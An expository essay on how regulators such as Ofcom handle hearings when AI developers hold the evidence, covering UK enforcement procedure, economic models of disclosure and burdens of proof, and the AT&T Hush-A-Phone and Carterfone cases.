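# Hearings between AI developers and regulators when the developer holds the evidence

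## What a regulatory hearing is and what the developer controls

A regulatory hearing is the exchange between a public authority and a company before the authority fines the company, orders it to change a product or takes the product off the market. The authority states its case, the company answers, and someone then decides. Lawyers call the whole exchange a "hearing", even though in many cases nobody speaks aloud. Telephone companies, drug makers and banks have gone through such hearings for decades, but AI developers are newer to them.

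Suppose a regulator suspects that a company released a chatbot knowing its safeguards were weak. The regulator has to write down what the company did wrong, when, and on what evidence. Its staff can open an account and type prompts, but the company ran the tests before release, keeps the records of what the chatbot produced for other people, and employs the engineers who can explain those records. The regulator therefore drafts its accusation largely from documents the company supplied. This is an information asymmetry, meaning that one side knows facts relevant to the decision that the other cannot easily find out.

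### From investigation to appeal

The steps are similar in many regulatory systems, and the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 sets them out. The Act places duties on social media platforms, search services and pornography sites, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces them. The Act applies to an AI model through the service that offers it. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) states that Ofcom opened an investigation into the platform X in January 2026 after reports that people were using its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images, including deepfakes of real people and children.

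An investigation normally opens with a letter setting out its scope, though Ofcom's *Online Safety Enforcement Guidance* (2024) lets staff delay the letter if they need to secure evidence first. Ofcom can then gather facts by sending an information notice, a binding demand that may cover records held abroad and material the company must create in order to comply. It can also summon current and former employees to interviews, carry out audits, enter premises, and call for a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert whom the company must help.

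Ofcom has a wide power to demand information, which Meta, TikTok and X failed to narrow in the High Court in October 2026. Ofcom had used notices to request six kinds of information from them, on matters such as user numbers and content moderation. According to Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026), the companies argued that Ofcom was using a general power to get round the limits of a separate regime for public transparency reports. The court held that the two regimes had different purposes, since Ofcom wanted this information for its own use and perhaps could not lawfully publish it.

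Ofcom may issue a provisional notice of contravention if it considers that there are "reasonable grounds for believing" a company has broken a duty. This is the British form of what other systems call the notice, a written statement that a regulator sends to a firm before the decision, setting out what it proposes to find or do and why. The provisional notice must name the duty and give Ofcom's reasons. If Ofcom proposes a fine, the notice must also indicate the amount and explain it.

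Even a provisional notice limits what Ofcom can do next. The final fine cannot exceed the figure in the notice, with a narrow exception for connected companies. If new evidence leads Ofcom to consider materially changing its findings, it must withdraw the notice and either issue another or close the case. A developer that produces an important document only after the notice can therefore set the case back a stage, intentionally or not.

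When the firm receives the notice, it also gets access to the file, which is the right to see the documents the regulator has gathered, except confidential material. Ofcom gives narrower access, providing the evidence it relies on and sometimes just listing the documents that came from the company itself. Access matters to most companies because they do not know what the regulator has collected. An AI developer will often have supplied most of the file, so it learns more about the regulator's theory of the facts than about the facts themselves.

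The company then replies to the notice, in writing or in person, with its evidence. This reply is called its representations. The company typically has at least 20 working days to reply in writing, and longer in complex cases. Ofcom can shorten this period if, for example, a continuing failure is causing significant harm. An oral hearing usually follows 10 to 20 working days after the written deadline. A senior official who took no part in the investigation chairs the hearing and makes the final decision.

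To find against the company, Ofcom must be "satisfied" that the failure occurred, a stricter test than the one for sending the notice. It then issues a confirmation decision, which can order changes to the service and impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The company may appeal to the Upper Tribunal, but section 168 of the Online Safety Act requires the tribunal to apply the principles of judicial review. Broadly, the tribunal decides whether Ofcom acted lawfully, rationally and fairly, and does not decide the case afresh. It can dismiss the appeal, or quash the decision and send it back to Ofcom. In practice, the facts are therefore settled during the company's exchange with Ofcom. Appealing is still fairly cheap. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that companies that lose these appeals will not generally have to pay the regulator's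 costs.

### Why the law insists on a reply

A hearing helps the regulator get the facts right, because the company knows its product better and can point out errors such as a misread table or a test of the wrong version. It is also a matter of fairness, since nobody should lose money or a business on a charge they had no chance to answer. American constitutional law weighs both accuracy and fairness. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the amount of procedure required depends on the private interest at stake, the risk of error and how far more procedure would reduce it, and the burden on the government.

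The accuracy argument for a right to reply is weaker when the company holds nearly all the evidence, because the company has reason to correct only the mistakes that hurt it. The regulator needs other rules to obtain evidence of mistakes in the company's favour.

Fairness also requires the decision-maker to keep an open mind, an obvious concern when the same body investigates and decides. In the case about information notices, TikTok argued that Ofcom had wanted a database of company information since at least late 2024 and found its legal justification later. Administrative Court Blog notes that the test is whether a fair-minded observer would see a real possibility that Ofcom had closed its mind, and that even a strong leaning is not enough. The court rejected the claim and found that Ofcom had consulted before issuing the notices.

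### A judge, or the agency that also decides

In a trial-type hearing, a judge or hearing officer presides, and the agency's staff and the company appear as opposing parties. Witnesses testify and face cross-examination, and the decision is based on the record the two sides have made. Many US federal agencies hold such hearings before administrative law judges, who usually work for the agency but must not be supervised by its investigators or prosecutors. The agency's leadership can often review the judge's decision.

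Ofcom's procedure is a written exchange between the company and Ofcom, which also decides the case. It also includes an oral hearing, where the company speaks and officials question it, usually without complainants present. The guidance does not provide for the company to cross-examine the case team, so officials need not defend their technical reasoning under hostile questioning.

An engineer under cross-examination may have to explain why a safety test left out the hardest prompts, while a carefully drafted written answer can avoid the subject. Cross-examination can also reveal that a government expert has misunderstood a log. Written exchanges are faster and give technical staff on both sides time to study the data, and Ofcom's power to interview employees partly makes up for the lack of cross-examination.

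### Who has to prove what

"Burden of proof" covers two rules. The burden of production requires a party to offer evidence on a point or lose that point. The burden of persuasion determines which side loses if the evidence leaves the decision-maker undecided.

Suppose a developer claims that its filter stops nearly all requests for help in making a weapon. If the developer bears the burden of production, it must submit its test results or lose the point. Once it does, the regulator may still have to show that the filter is inadequate. If the developer also bears the burden of persuasion, it loses the point if the results are inconclusive, even though it submitted them.

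Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom bears the burden of persuasion on a breach, because it can confirm a failure only if it is satisfied that one occurred. In the court challenge to Ofcom's information notices, Meta, TikTok and X bore the burden. X said that compliance would cost it millions of pounds, The Straits Times reported in *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026). The companies lost because they did not show that the demands were disproportionately burdensome, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*.

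A decision-maker can also draw an adverse inference, which means treating a party's failure to produce evidence it holds as a sign that the evidence is against it, because a company with a reassuring test result would normally show it. The inference depends on the evidence existing and on the company having no innocent reason to withhold it. For example, a log may never have existed, or a file may contain information that someone could use to cause harm.

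Ofcom can punish silence as an offence against the Act in its own right. In September 2026 it fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and a further £30,000 for ignoring a binding information request. It also issued a provisional notice to the message board 4chan after provisionally finding that 4chan had failed to comply with two information requests. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications issued a provisional notice of contravention to 4chan* dates the notice to 13 August 2025. Silence is easy to prove because Ofcom already has the relevant papers. The annexes to its *Provisional Notice of Contravention* (2025) include the two requests and the correspondence with 4chan. But a fine for silence leaves the original question unanswered, and a company that fears the answer may prefer to be fined.

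The Act does stop a company from avoiding the safety duty by failing to carry out a proper risk assessment and then pleading that it had identified no risk. If Ofcom's own investigation finds a risk of serious harm that the company is not managing effectively, Ofcom can apply the duty as if the company's assessment had identified that risk.

### What the developer holds

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, sorts the relevant information into four domains: the model, the system around it, governance and operations. Six kinds of evidence matter most to a regulator trying to prove a case.

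- Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model responds. An examiner who has them can run the model without the company's filters, study its internal activity, and retrain it slightly to see whether a refusal conceals an ability.
- Internal model versions include earlier releases, models without safeguards and models the company has not released. A case about harm in January needs the January version, and the public may be using a different one by the time anybody investigates.
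- Logs record what users asked, what the model produced or did, and which warnings the company's monitoring raised. They are the best evidence of how often something happened to real people. A regulator's own prompts cannot supply that number.
- Unpublished test results, together with incident reports and the minutes of release decisions, bear on what the company knew and when. Published results may be accurate and still be a flattering selection.
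- Training records show what data the company used, what behaviour it rewarded and how much computing power it spent. They help to establish whether a fault followed from a choice, and whether a model is large enough to fall under a particular law.
- Staff can say what the other items mean. A column in a log may have an abbreviation for a title and a definition that changed halfway through the year, and perhaps three people know about it.

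*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) applies a rule from the auditing profession to auditors inside the company: below a minimum level of access, they can offer only limited assurance. Companies have a legitimate reason to limit access, though, because each additional person with access to the weights adds to the risk of theft or sabotage.

### What a paying customer can find out

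Anyone with an ordinary paid account can learn a fair amount about a model without access to the company's servers. They can send it thousands of prompts, count its refusals, try rewordings that get past the safeguards, and repeat the test a month later. For example, The News International, citing Reuters, reported findings that Grok still produced sexualised images of people on request, even when the user had said the subjects did not consent.

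Yet such a result may not amount to a breach. The Online Safety Act regulates a company's systems and processes, and Ofcom accepts in its guidance that illegal content on a service does not necessarily put the provider in breach. A bad image shows that a safeguard failed once. Whether the safeguard was reasonable depends on how often it fails, what the company's tests had predicted and how the company responded to the warnings. A customer cannot learn any of this from a subscription, and cannot tell whether the model or a filter in front of it refused a request, or whether the company has quietly changed either since the events in question.

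An agency that receives a developer's files still needs someone who knows what to ask for and whether the answer is complete. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) argues that disclosure works only where agencies have the expertise to identify and verify the relevant information. Some US agencies also lacked the necessary legal powers. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), from NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, quotes a Brookings Institution analysis that found many agencies had no authority to make companies retain models and data, or to subpoena them. Ofcom is better placed than most. Its chair told the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee in *The work of Ofcom* (2026) that it had 450 people who were not there before it took on online safety, though that figure does not show how many of them can interpret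 a training log.

Sometimes the government holds evidence that the company cannot see, such as complaints from rivals, reports from whistleblowers or classified intelligence. Ofcom may redact or withhold third parties' confidential material after weighing confidentiality against the company's rights of defence. When a government acts on national security grounds, the company may have to answer a case without seeing the main evidence.

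Regulators and legislators have tried three remedies for the developer's advantage. Compelled disclosure is a legal duty to provide documents, data or model access on demand, backed by a penalty. Ofcom's information notices are one example, and the European Commission also has powers to access AI models. An independent assessor is an outside technical expert who examines the firm's product or records and reports to the regulator or the public. Shifting the burden of proof requires a firm that calls its model safe to prove it, and economists have modelled when such a rule leads a firm to disclose evidence it would rather withhold.

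## How disclosure rules and burdens of proof draw out evidence

A regulator that draws an adverse inference treats a firm's silence as evidence against it. Economists have worked out how strong that inference can be, and when it leads a firm to disclose evidence that damages its own case. Most write about salesmen or company managers, but Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, also had regulation in mind. He described a "persuasion game" in which an interested party, such as a regulated firm, can withhold facts from a decision-maker but cannot misstate them.

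### Why silence can count against a firm

Suppose every AI model has a safety score between 0 and 100, with each value equally likely, and only the developer knows the score. If all developers stayed silent, the regulator would assume the average, 50. A developer with a score of 80 would rather show it than be treated as a 50, and so would every other developer above 50. That leaves only developers below 50 silent, so the regulator lowers its assumption to 25. Developers between 25 and 50 now have a reason to disclose, and the assumption falls to 12.5, then 6.25, and so on towards 0. In the end, every developer except the worst discloses.

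Economists call this unravelling. In the Duke University lecture slides *BA 932 Session 5 Verifiable Disclosure with Strategic Withholding*, Jiang (2023) works through the same steps using the example of a manager selling a company. Jiang credits the result to Milgrom and Sanford Grossman, who reached it independently in 1981.

Milgrom's proof is more general. A firm can always disclose everything, so it will withhold facts only if the decision-maker will think at least as well of it as after full disclosure. But a decision-maker who understands the firm's motives judges withholding firms correctly on average. Overrating some of them would therefore mean underrating others, and the underrated firms would do better to disclose.

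The regulator should be equally sceptical of vague claims. If a developer states that its model scores "at least 60", the regulator should assume 60, because a developer whose model scored 75 would have given the higher figure.

### What the argument requires

The regulator has to be able to check what the firm tells it. Milgrom assumed an extreme version of this, in which the decision-maker can verify each fact and also the statement "I have reported everything I know."

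It is especially hard to check whether an AI developer's disclosure is complete. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined rules such as California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. An outsider who already has a particular document can sometimes test whether a developer trained on it without reporting it, but has little chance of establishing that the disclosure is complete without knowing which documents to try. No one can find out by questioning a model whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether the developer accurately reported its data workers' pay.

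Firms also disclose less when disclosure itself harms them. Jiang sets out a 1983 model in which a firm loses something by disclosing, perhaps because rivals learn from it. Suppose the loss is worth c points on the 0-to-100 scale. If all firms below some cut-off stay silent, the regulator assumes half the cut-off for each of them. A firm exactly at the cut-off must do equally well whether it discloses or stays silent, so the cut-off minus c equals half the cut-off, which makes the cut-off 2c. A loss of 10 points therefore keeps every firm below 20 silent. For an AI developer, the harm might include the risk that a leaked test report teaches attackers how to get past a safeguard. A regulator that can keep the report confidential will see more of the bad results.

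Finally, the regulator has to know what to be sceptical about. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) found that a decision-maker who is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant facts and an interested party's preferences may need only that one party. Without those advantages, even several competing parties are not generally enough. A regulator that has never heard of a certain kind of safety test will not notice that a developer has left it out.

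### When the firm may have nothing to show

Unravelling also depends on the regulator knowing that the firm has the evidence. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when the regulator doesn't know this, a firm with bad information can stay silent and pass for a firm with no information. Jung and Kwon developed the model in 1988.

To see how much developers can hide, keep the scores from 0 to 100, and let p be the probability that a developer has a test result and t the score below which developers hide their results. A share 1 − p of developers have no result, and their models would average 50 if tested. A further share p × t/100 have a result below t and hide it. Their scores are spread evenly from 0 to t, so they average t/2. The regulator cannot tell the two groups apart, so it gives every silent developer the average score of the two groups combined.

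A developer whose score is exactly t does equally well by speaking or by staying silent, so t must equal that average:

t = [50(1 − p) + (t/2)(p × t/100)] / [(1 − p) + p × t/100]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives the equation that Jiang derives for the general case, applied to these scores:

(1 − p)(50 − t) = p × t²/200

The solution is t = 100√(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)). The table applies it to 1,000 developers.

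| Chance that a developer has a result (p) | Cut-off (t) | Developers with no result | Developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 9 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 24 | 100 | 216 |
| 0.5 | 41 | 500 | 207 |

When p is 0.9, about two-thirds of the silent developers are hiding a result. The regulator treats every silent developer as if its result were 24. This benefits the developers whose hidden results average 12, at the expense of those with no result, whose models would average 50 if tested.

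Developers can therefore hide a good deal of bad news when there is even a small doubt about whether evidence exists. If one developer in a hundred has no result, the others can hide any result below 9. The cut-off falls to 5 if only about three developers in 1,000 have no result.

A developer with a good reputation can hide evidence more easily, because the regulator assumes better things about it when it stays silent. If scores ran from 50 to 100 and p was 0.9, developers would hide every score below 62.

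The law can make a firm's silence informative by making it rare for firms to lack test results. A duty to run a specified test raises p, and so does a duty to keep the result. The regulator can then assume that a missing result is probably a bad one. This works only if firms usually obey the duty. If the regulator knows that half the industry ignores it, the bottom row of the table applies again. Outside events can have a similar effect. Jiang notes that managers are more likely to release bad news as an earnings announcement approaches, when investors are surer that the managers know the figures.

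A firm with a duty to disclose results can still choose to withhold them. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, compares disclosure rules to speed limits, which some motorists break after weighing the likely penalty. Dye modelled US securities law, under which a company that withholds important information may have to compensate investors who bought its shares at an inflated price. Higher damages or better detection sometimes led companies in the model to withhold more, because investors who expect compensation value a silent company's shares differently, which changes what the company gains by staying silent. A fine paid to the state gives investors no compensation to expect, so this finding is a weak argument against fines.

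Dye's result about reporting thresholds is more relevant to AI incidents. When firms must disclose nearly everything, a slightly higher threshold lets them hide more. But when the threshold is already high, raising it further can lead them to disclose more, because investors become more suspicious of silence. A legislature deciding how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it therefore cannot assume that a lower threshold always produces more information.

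### The cost of assuming the worst

A regulator could avoid the averaging problem by treating every silent developer as if its result were 0. Any developer with a result above 0 would then disclose it, whatever the value of p, though one with a result of 0 might not.

The harm falls on developers that truly have no result. There are 100 of them in 1,000 when p is 0.9 and 500 when p is 0.5. If the regulator withdraws any model that scores below 30, it withdraws all the untested models, even though seven in ten would have passed.

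How unfair this is depends on why the result is missing. A developer that can run a standard test soon and at modest cost can avoid the 0 by doing so, and the rule gives it good reason to. But a developer cannot test an old model version that no longer exists, or produce the result of a test that nobody has yet devised. Assuming the worst is therefore reasonable when the law already required a known test and the developer had time to run it. In other cases, the regulator would be punishing the developer for bad luck or for the regulator's own failure to ask earlier.

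### Which side should produce the evidence

A burden of production determines in advance which side loses if neither presents evidence. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, argue that courts can use it to keep the cost of a dispute down. In their model, both sides know what the evidence contains, and the court sees either all of it or none. The side with the burden presents the evidence only if it favours that side. The other side never presents it, because that side will either win by default or lose anyway.

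The expected cost of placing the burden on one side is therefore the probability that the evidence favours that side, multiplied by that side's cost of presenting it. The court should place the burden on the side with the lower expected cost.

Suppose a regulator would have to spend £500,000 to prove that a developer's safeguards were inadequate, because its staff would have to request and search thousands of files. The developer knows which files matter and could prove for £100,000 that the safeguards were adequate. If one developer in ten has inadequate safeguards, the average cost per case is £50,000 (10% of £500,000) when the regulator carries the burden of proof and £90,000 (90% of £100,000) when the developer does. The regulator should carry the burden even though its evidence costs five times as much, because otherwise the nine developers in ten with adequate safeguards would have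 to pay to prove it.

Suppose a serious incident has occurred of a kind that usually follows from poor safeguards, and the chance of a breach is one in two. The burden of proof costs £250,000 on average if the regulator carries it and £50,000 if the developer does, so it should move to the developer.

Hay and Spier find that courts' behavior reflects both considerations. A surgeon who leaves an implement inside a patient may have to produce evidence of having taken care, because careful surgeons almost never leave one behind. In the US Tax Court, the taxpayer has the burden of proof, even when the tax authority brings the claim, because the taxpayer has better access to the records. Drug law places a burden on the company that wants to sell the drug, and some American AI bills would place a similar burden on developers.

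Courts can also shift the burden of producing evidence partway through a case. In a US employment discrimination case, an employee may first show that the employer treated them differently from similar colleagues. The employer must then produce evidence of a lawful reason for the difference. This arrangement suits a regulator that can test a chatbot from an ordinary account but cannot see the logs. The regulator could show that the safeguards repeatedly fail when it enters its own prompts, and the developer would then have to produce its records or lose on that issue.

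The burden of production is separate from the degree of certainty the law requires. Hay and Spier imagine a defendant who could show conclusive evidence, such as an undisputed videotape, but does not. If both sides expected silence to count against the defendant, the court can infer that the tape is damaging, whether the law requires 1% certainty or 99%.

Their two main assumptions fit an AI developer badly. A regulator often does not know what the developer's files contain, so placing the burden on the regulator may let a developer with poor safeguards win. The cost comparison leaves out such errors, and counting them strengthens the case for placing the burden on the developer. But the developer can also present only the favourable evidence when nobody else can supply the rest, so its proof is worth less. In a companion article, Hay also considers the decision to sue, out-of-court settlement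 and the parties' own uncertainty about the merits, and regards all three as critical to using the burden well.

Sanchirico (2008) concludes in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* that if the aim is to encourage good conduct, and the dispute is about one party's conduct, the other party should carry the burden of proof. This seems to favour developers.

The example above suggests why. Suppose the fine is £1 million. If a careful developer must spend £100,000 to prove its care, being careful saves it only £900,000. If the regulator must prove carelessness, a careful developer pays nothing and saves the full £1 million. But this assumes that the regulator can prove its case. If it succeeds against only half of careless developers, being careful saves £500,000 on average, and putting the burden on the developer gives it a stronger incentive to be careful. Sanchirico's conclusion is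 therefore least persuasive where the developer knows most relative to the regulator.

The burden of proof may also influence what evidence exists. Parisi, Pi and Guerra point out in *Access to Evidence in Private International Law* that burdens of proof and rules on obtaining an opponent's documents can both affect how much a potential wrongdoer invests in evidence before any accident. A developer that expects to have to prove it took care has a reason to keep detailed logs. If the regulator has the burden and no power to demand records, those logs are mostly a risk to the developer.

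### One investigator or opposed advocates

Ofcom's case team is supposed to look for evidence on both sides. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why two opposed investigators may find more evidence than a single neutral one. In the paper, an employer cannot easily see how hard an investigator has searched, so it bases the investigator's pay on the decision that follows.

In a simple version, a search for evidence against a developer costs £10,000 and has a 40% chance of success. A search for evidence in the developer's favour costs the same and is equally likely to succeed. If both searches succeed, the evidence cancels out and the case ends as if neither had. A neutral investigator earns a bonus only when the evidence favours one side.

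The second search is unattractive to this investigator because it may destroy the value of the first. It raises the chance of a bonus from 40% to only 48%, but doubles the cost. The investigator will do both searches only if the bonus reaches £125,000, at which point the expected payment is £60,000. If each search had at least a 50% chance of success, no bonus would be large enough.

Another option is to hire one advocate for each side and pay each only if that side wins. An advocate wins when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which has a 24% chance, so a bonus of about £41,700 covers the £10,000 cost of searching on average. The two advocates together cost an average of £20,000, a third of what the neutral investigator costs for the same two searches.

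*Partisan Advocates*, a later article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the model to contracts that also pay for the information an agent provides, and likewise concludes that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones. Few regulators pay their staff by results, but the problem does not depend on a cash bonus. An official whose standing depends on bringing successful cases has little reason to keep looking for a document that would end one.

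Milgrom and Roberts found that a decision-maker needs less prior knowledge and strategic skill when the parties' interests conflict strongly enough, because each side can point out what the other has omitted.

But an advocate can point out only what they can find. If the advocate against the developer cannot get the files and has a 4% chance of success, the necessary bonus rises tenfold, to about £417,000. Allowing a consumer group or a rival to argue against a developer will therefore achieve little unless somebody first obtains the records. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosure is costly, an additional interested party can even leave the decision-maker worse off. Under some conditions, each party discloses less because it expects the others to disclose more.

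### How a firm with the burden can respond

A firm that has to produce evidence will choose the evidence that favours it most. Milgrom modelled a decision-maker who can absorb only a limited number of facts, and found an equilibrium in which the interested party always reports the most favourable ones. Suppose a developer runs ten independent tests, each equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100, and accurately reports only the best three. Those three will average about 82, although such tests average 50 overall.

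A regulator can allow for the selection only if it knows there were ten tests, not three. The best remedy is therefore to require the developer to register each test before running it and to report every result, including those of tests it abandoned. A less complete remedy is for the regulator to treat missing results sceptically. Jiang explains a 1994 model by Shin in which a manager learns only some test results, reports the good ones and suppresses the bad.

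Suppose there are three equally likely levels of safety, and the developer has an 80% chance of learning whether its model reaches each level. It reports that the model reaches at least level 2 and does not mention level 3. A trusting reader would estimate a one in two chance that the model is only at level 2. A reader who expects developers to withhold bad results would estimate five in six, because a developer with a level 3 model would probably have known and reported it. The sceptical reader's estimates are right on average, but that reader cannot tell whether a particular developer hid a failure or never learned the result.

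A firm can also submit too much information. Wagner (2011) argues in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* that American administrative law has no way to control the flow of information into an agency, and that some of its rules unintentionally encourage participants to overwhelm the agency. A developer might answer a request for safety tests with four million lines of logs and leave the staff to find the relevant part.

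Whether this tactic works depends partly on who has the burden of persuasion. If the regulator has to prove a breach, confusion helps the developer. If the developer has to prove that its model is safe, it loses when the regulator cannot follow the evidence, so it has a reason to submit a short, clear account. This incentive works when the product stays off the market until the decision. When the product is already on sale, the developer may be content with a long delay, whoever has the burden. The regulator then needs deadlines, length limits, and the power to see the underlying records if it doubts the developer's account.

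The most serious objection is that firms may avoid learning bad news. Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, argues that American environmental law does not require companies to assess the harm they may cause, and penalises those that assess it by regulating them further. The Center for Effective Government's *Lacking the Information We Need to Protect the Public* reproduces Wagner's argument that when the stakes are high, companies also invest in discrediting public research suggesting that their activities are harmful.

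Compelled disclosure can make this problem worse. Suppose developers must publish any safety score they have, but no law requires them to test. The regulator withdraws models that score below 30 and treats untested models as if they had scored 50. A developer that doesn't test keeps its model on sale, while one that tests takes a 30% chance of having its model withdrawn and gains nothing if it passes. Without the duty to publish, testing would not carry this risk, because the developer could show a good score and withhold a bad one.

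For decades, American chemical law rewarded manufacturers for not knowing the risks of their products. Until Congress amended it in 2016, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required manufacturers to test a chemical only if the Environmental Protection Agency told them to, and the agency needed some scientific evidence of a risk before it could order the tests. According to *Using Competition-Based Regulation to Bridge the Toxics Data Gap*, the agency ordered tests on fewer than 200 chemicals in nearly thirty years.

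A duty to test before sale answers much of this objection, because a firm then gains nothing by remaining ignorant. So does a rule like the Online Safety Act's, which stops a firm from relying in its defence on a risk assessment that it failed to do properly. Both rules work best for hazards that the regulator can describe in advance. For a newer hazard, the developer may have to design the test itself and can choose an easy one, so the regulator or an independent assessor needs some say in which tests count.

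## AT&T and the right to attach equipment to the telephone network, 1955–1977

For much of the twentieth century, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) decided what its customers could attach to their telephones. AT&T and its local operating companies, together called the Bell System, ran most of the country's telephone network. One subsidiary, Western Electric, made the equipment, and another, Bell Telephone Laboratories, did the research. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulated interstate service and required AT&T to file a tariff, a document setting out its prices and conditions. The tariff forbade customers to attach any device "not furnished by the telephone company". A customer who did so anyway could lose service.

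AT&T argued that it needed complete control over the network because it was responsible for it. It said outside devices might harm the network and would divide responsibility for making it work. It also said the makers of these devices would resist any network improvement that made their products obsolete.

The FCC could not easily check these claims because AT&T had the network, the fault records and most of the engineers who understood them. The FCC's telephone staff, the Common Carrier Bureau, had few specialists. When 55 corporations submitted thousands of pages to a separate inquiry into computers and communications, the bureau had to hire the Stanford Research Institute to analyse them, according to History of Computer Communications' *Carterfone, Computer Inquiry I and Deregulation 1967-1968*.

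### Hush-A-Phone

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. Its maker had sold it since 1921, and more than 125,000 had gone into use. When the telephone companies told sellers and customers that the tariff prohibited it, the maker complained to the FCC in December 1948. The FCC held hearings in January 1950 and heard oral argument in November 1951. It dismissed the complaint four years later, in December 1955.

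The only physical effect the telephone companies claimed was that users would more often leave the telephone off the hook, because the device was clumsy and unbalanced. The FCC called this "largely conjectural" and relied instead on sound quality. When a user pressed the cup against the face for maximum privacy, the listener heard a quieter and somewhat distorted voice. The loss was up to 13 decibels, which leaves about a twentieth of the sound's power. In ordinary use the loss was negligible, but the FCC still concluded that the device was "deleterious to the telephone system".

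A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, reversed the FCC in November 1956. *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America* (1956) notes that the FCC had made no findings to support its conclusion of harm to the telephone system or the public. Only the two people on the call noticed any difference. The telephone companies accepted that a customer could cup a hand around the mouthpiece and speak quietly, which might distort the voice even more. The court held that customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

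AT&T's technical knowledge gave it little advantage here, because the judges could compare the cup with a cupped hand without inspecting the network. The case still took nearly eight years. The court remarked that AT&T could sell its own equipment until the FCC stopped it, while a rival had to wait for the FCC's permission. It called this "inherently unfair", and more so when the FCC was slow, but did not rule on the point.

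In February 1957 the FCC ordered AT&T to allow the Hush-A-Phone and any other device that did not injure AT&T's employees, its facilities or the public's use of the service. AT&T rewrote its tariff to allow harmless accessories, but kept a ban on any device that linked its lines to another communications system. The FCC let the new tariff take effect and for years cited the ban to people who asked about attachments, without considering whether the ban was lawful.

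### Carterfone and the burden of showing harm

In 1959, Thomas Carter, a Texan inventor, began selling the Carterfone, which fell under the remaining ban. It let someone on a two-way radio, such as a worker on an oil rig, talk to someone on the telephone. An operator placed an ordinary handset in a cradle, and the device passed sound between the telephone and the radio without a wire connecting them. Carter sold about 3,500. AT&T threatened to suspend service on lines that used them, according to History of Computer Communications' *Carterfone, ATT and the FCC 1948-1967*.

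Carter sued AT&T under the antitrust laws, and in 1966 the courts sent the technical questions to the FCC. The hearing took seven days in April 1967. The examiner, Chester Naumowicz, found that the Carterfone met a need and had no material adverse effect on the telephone system, so AT&T could not ban it in future. But he declined to condemn the past ban, largely because the telephone companies had not known that the device was harmless. He also accepted a general ban on outside interconnecting devices, because he saw a risk of "serious harm to the heart of the nation's communications network", so the maker of the next device would have needed its own hearing.

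The FCC's commissioners agreed with the examiner's findings about the device but rejected both of his concessions to AT&T. In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), they ruled that the tariff had been unlawful from the start because it banned harmless devices along with harmful ones. They found "no adequate showing" that AT&T had to forbid harmless connections to run the network, and nobody had shown that the risk the examiner feared was substantial. Keeping the ban for other devices would put "a clearly improper burden" on those who made and used them.

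AT&T now had to justify restricting a device, whereas previously the manufacturer had to win an exception. AT&T could study its own network far more cheaply than Carter could, and Hay and Spier give cheaper access to evidence as one reason for placing the burden of proof on a party. The commissioners also said it was irrelevant that AT&T had not known the Carterfone was harmless, because AT&T had banned the device without regard to its effects.

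After the ruling, AT&T could still prevent the use of devices that actually caused harm and set reasonable technical standards for the rest. A lawyer quoted in the trade magazine *Datamation* thought the carriers had lost largely because they could not prove harm, and expected them to look "doubly hard" for proof.

### AT&T's protective device

AT&T first asked for a delay, warning that customers would connect harmful equipment while the FCC reconsidered its ruling. According to an FCC order, the reply was that other clauses still in force already required customers' equipment not to interfere with the service. The FCC granted the delay anyway and later extended it to January 1969.

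By then AT&T had written a new tariff that let customers connect almost any equipment, on two main conditions. Equipment with a direct electrical connection had to connect through a "connecting arrangement", a protective unit that AT&T supplied and rented out. AT&T also had to supply the part that sent control signals into the network, which for most people meant the telephone and its dial. The tariff also set numerical limits on signals, such as a limit for directly connected equipment on the average power arriving at the telephone exchange of 12 decibels below one milliwatt, or about 0.06 milliwatts.

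Bernard Strassburg, who headed the Common Carrier Bureau, later testified that AT&T had gone well beyond what Carterfone required. Many manufacturers and users objected that the tariff still presumed every customer's dialling equipment to be harmful, and the Department of Justice asked the FCC to investigate. In *American Telephone and Telegraph Co. (A.T.&T.) "Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968), the FCC replied that Carterfone concerned additions to the telephone system and gave customers no right to replace parts of it. It let the tariff take effect without approving it or holding a hearing, and told its staff to discuss the remaining problems with the industry in informal technical conferences.

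Commissioner Nicholas Johnson dissented. He objected to settling the matter in private talks, where AT&T and large corporations would have engineers and lawyers but ordinary telephone users would have nobody. He wrote that Carterfone had shown that a hearing was "an excellent means of testing technical claims". He also noted that AT&T could operate under its new tariff until it chose to change it or the FCC began formal proceedings. The law required a hearing before the FCC could prescribe different terms, but AT&T's own terms could take effect without one. AT&T therefore lost nothing from the delay, and its customers paid rent for the protective units in the meantime.

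There were nearly a hundred kinds of protective unit by 1974, according to History of Computer Communications' *CPE Certification and Computer Inquiry II*, and 160,000 units were in use by July 1978.

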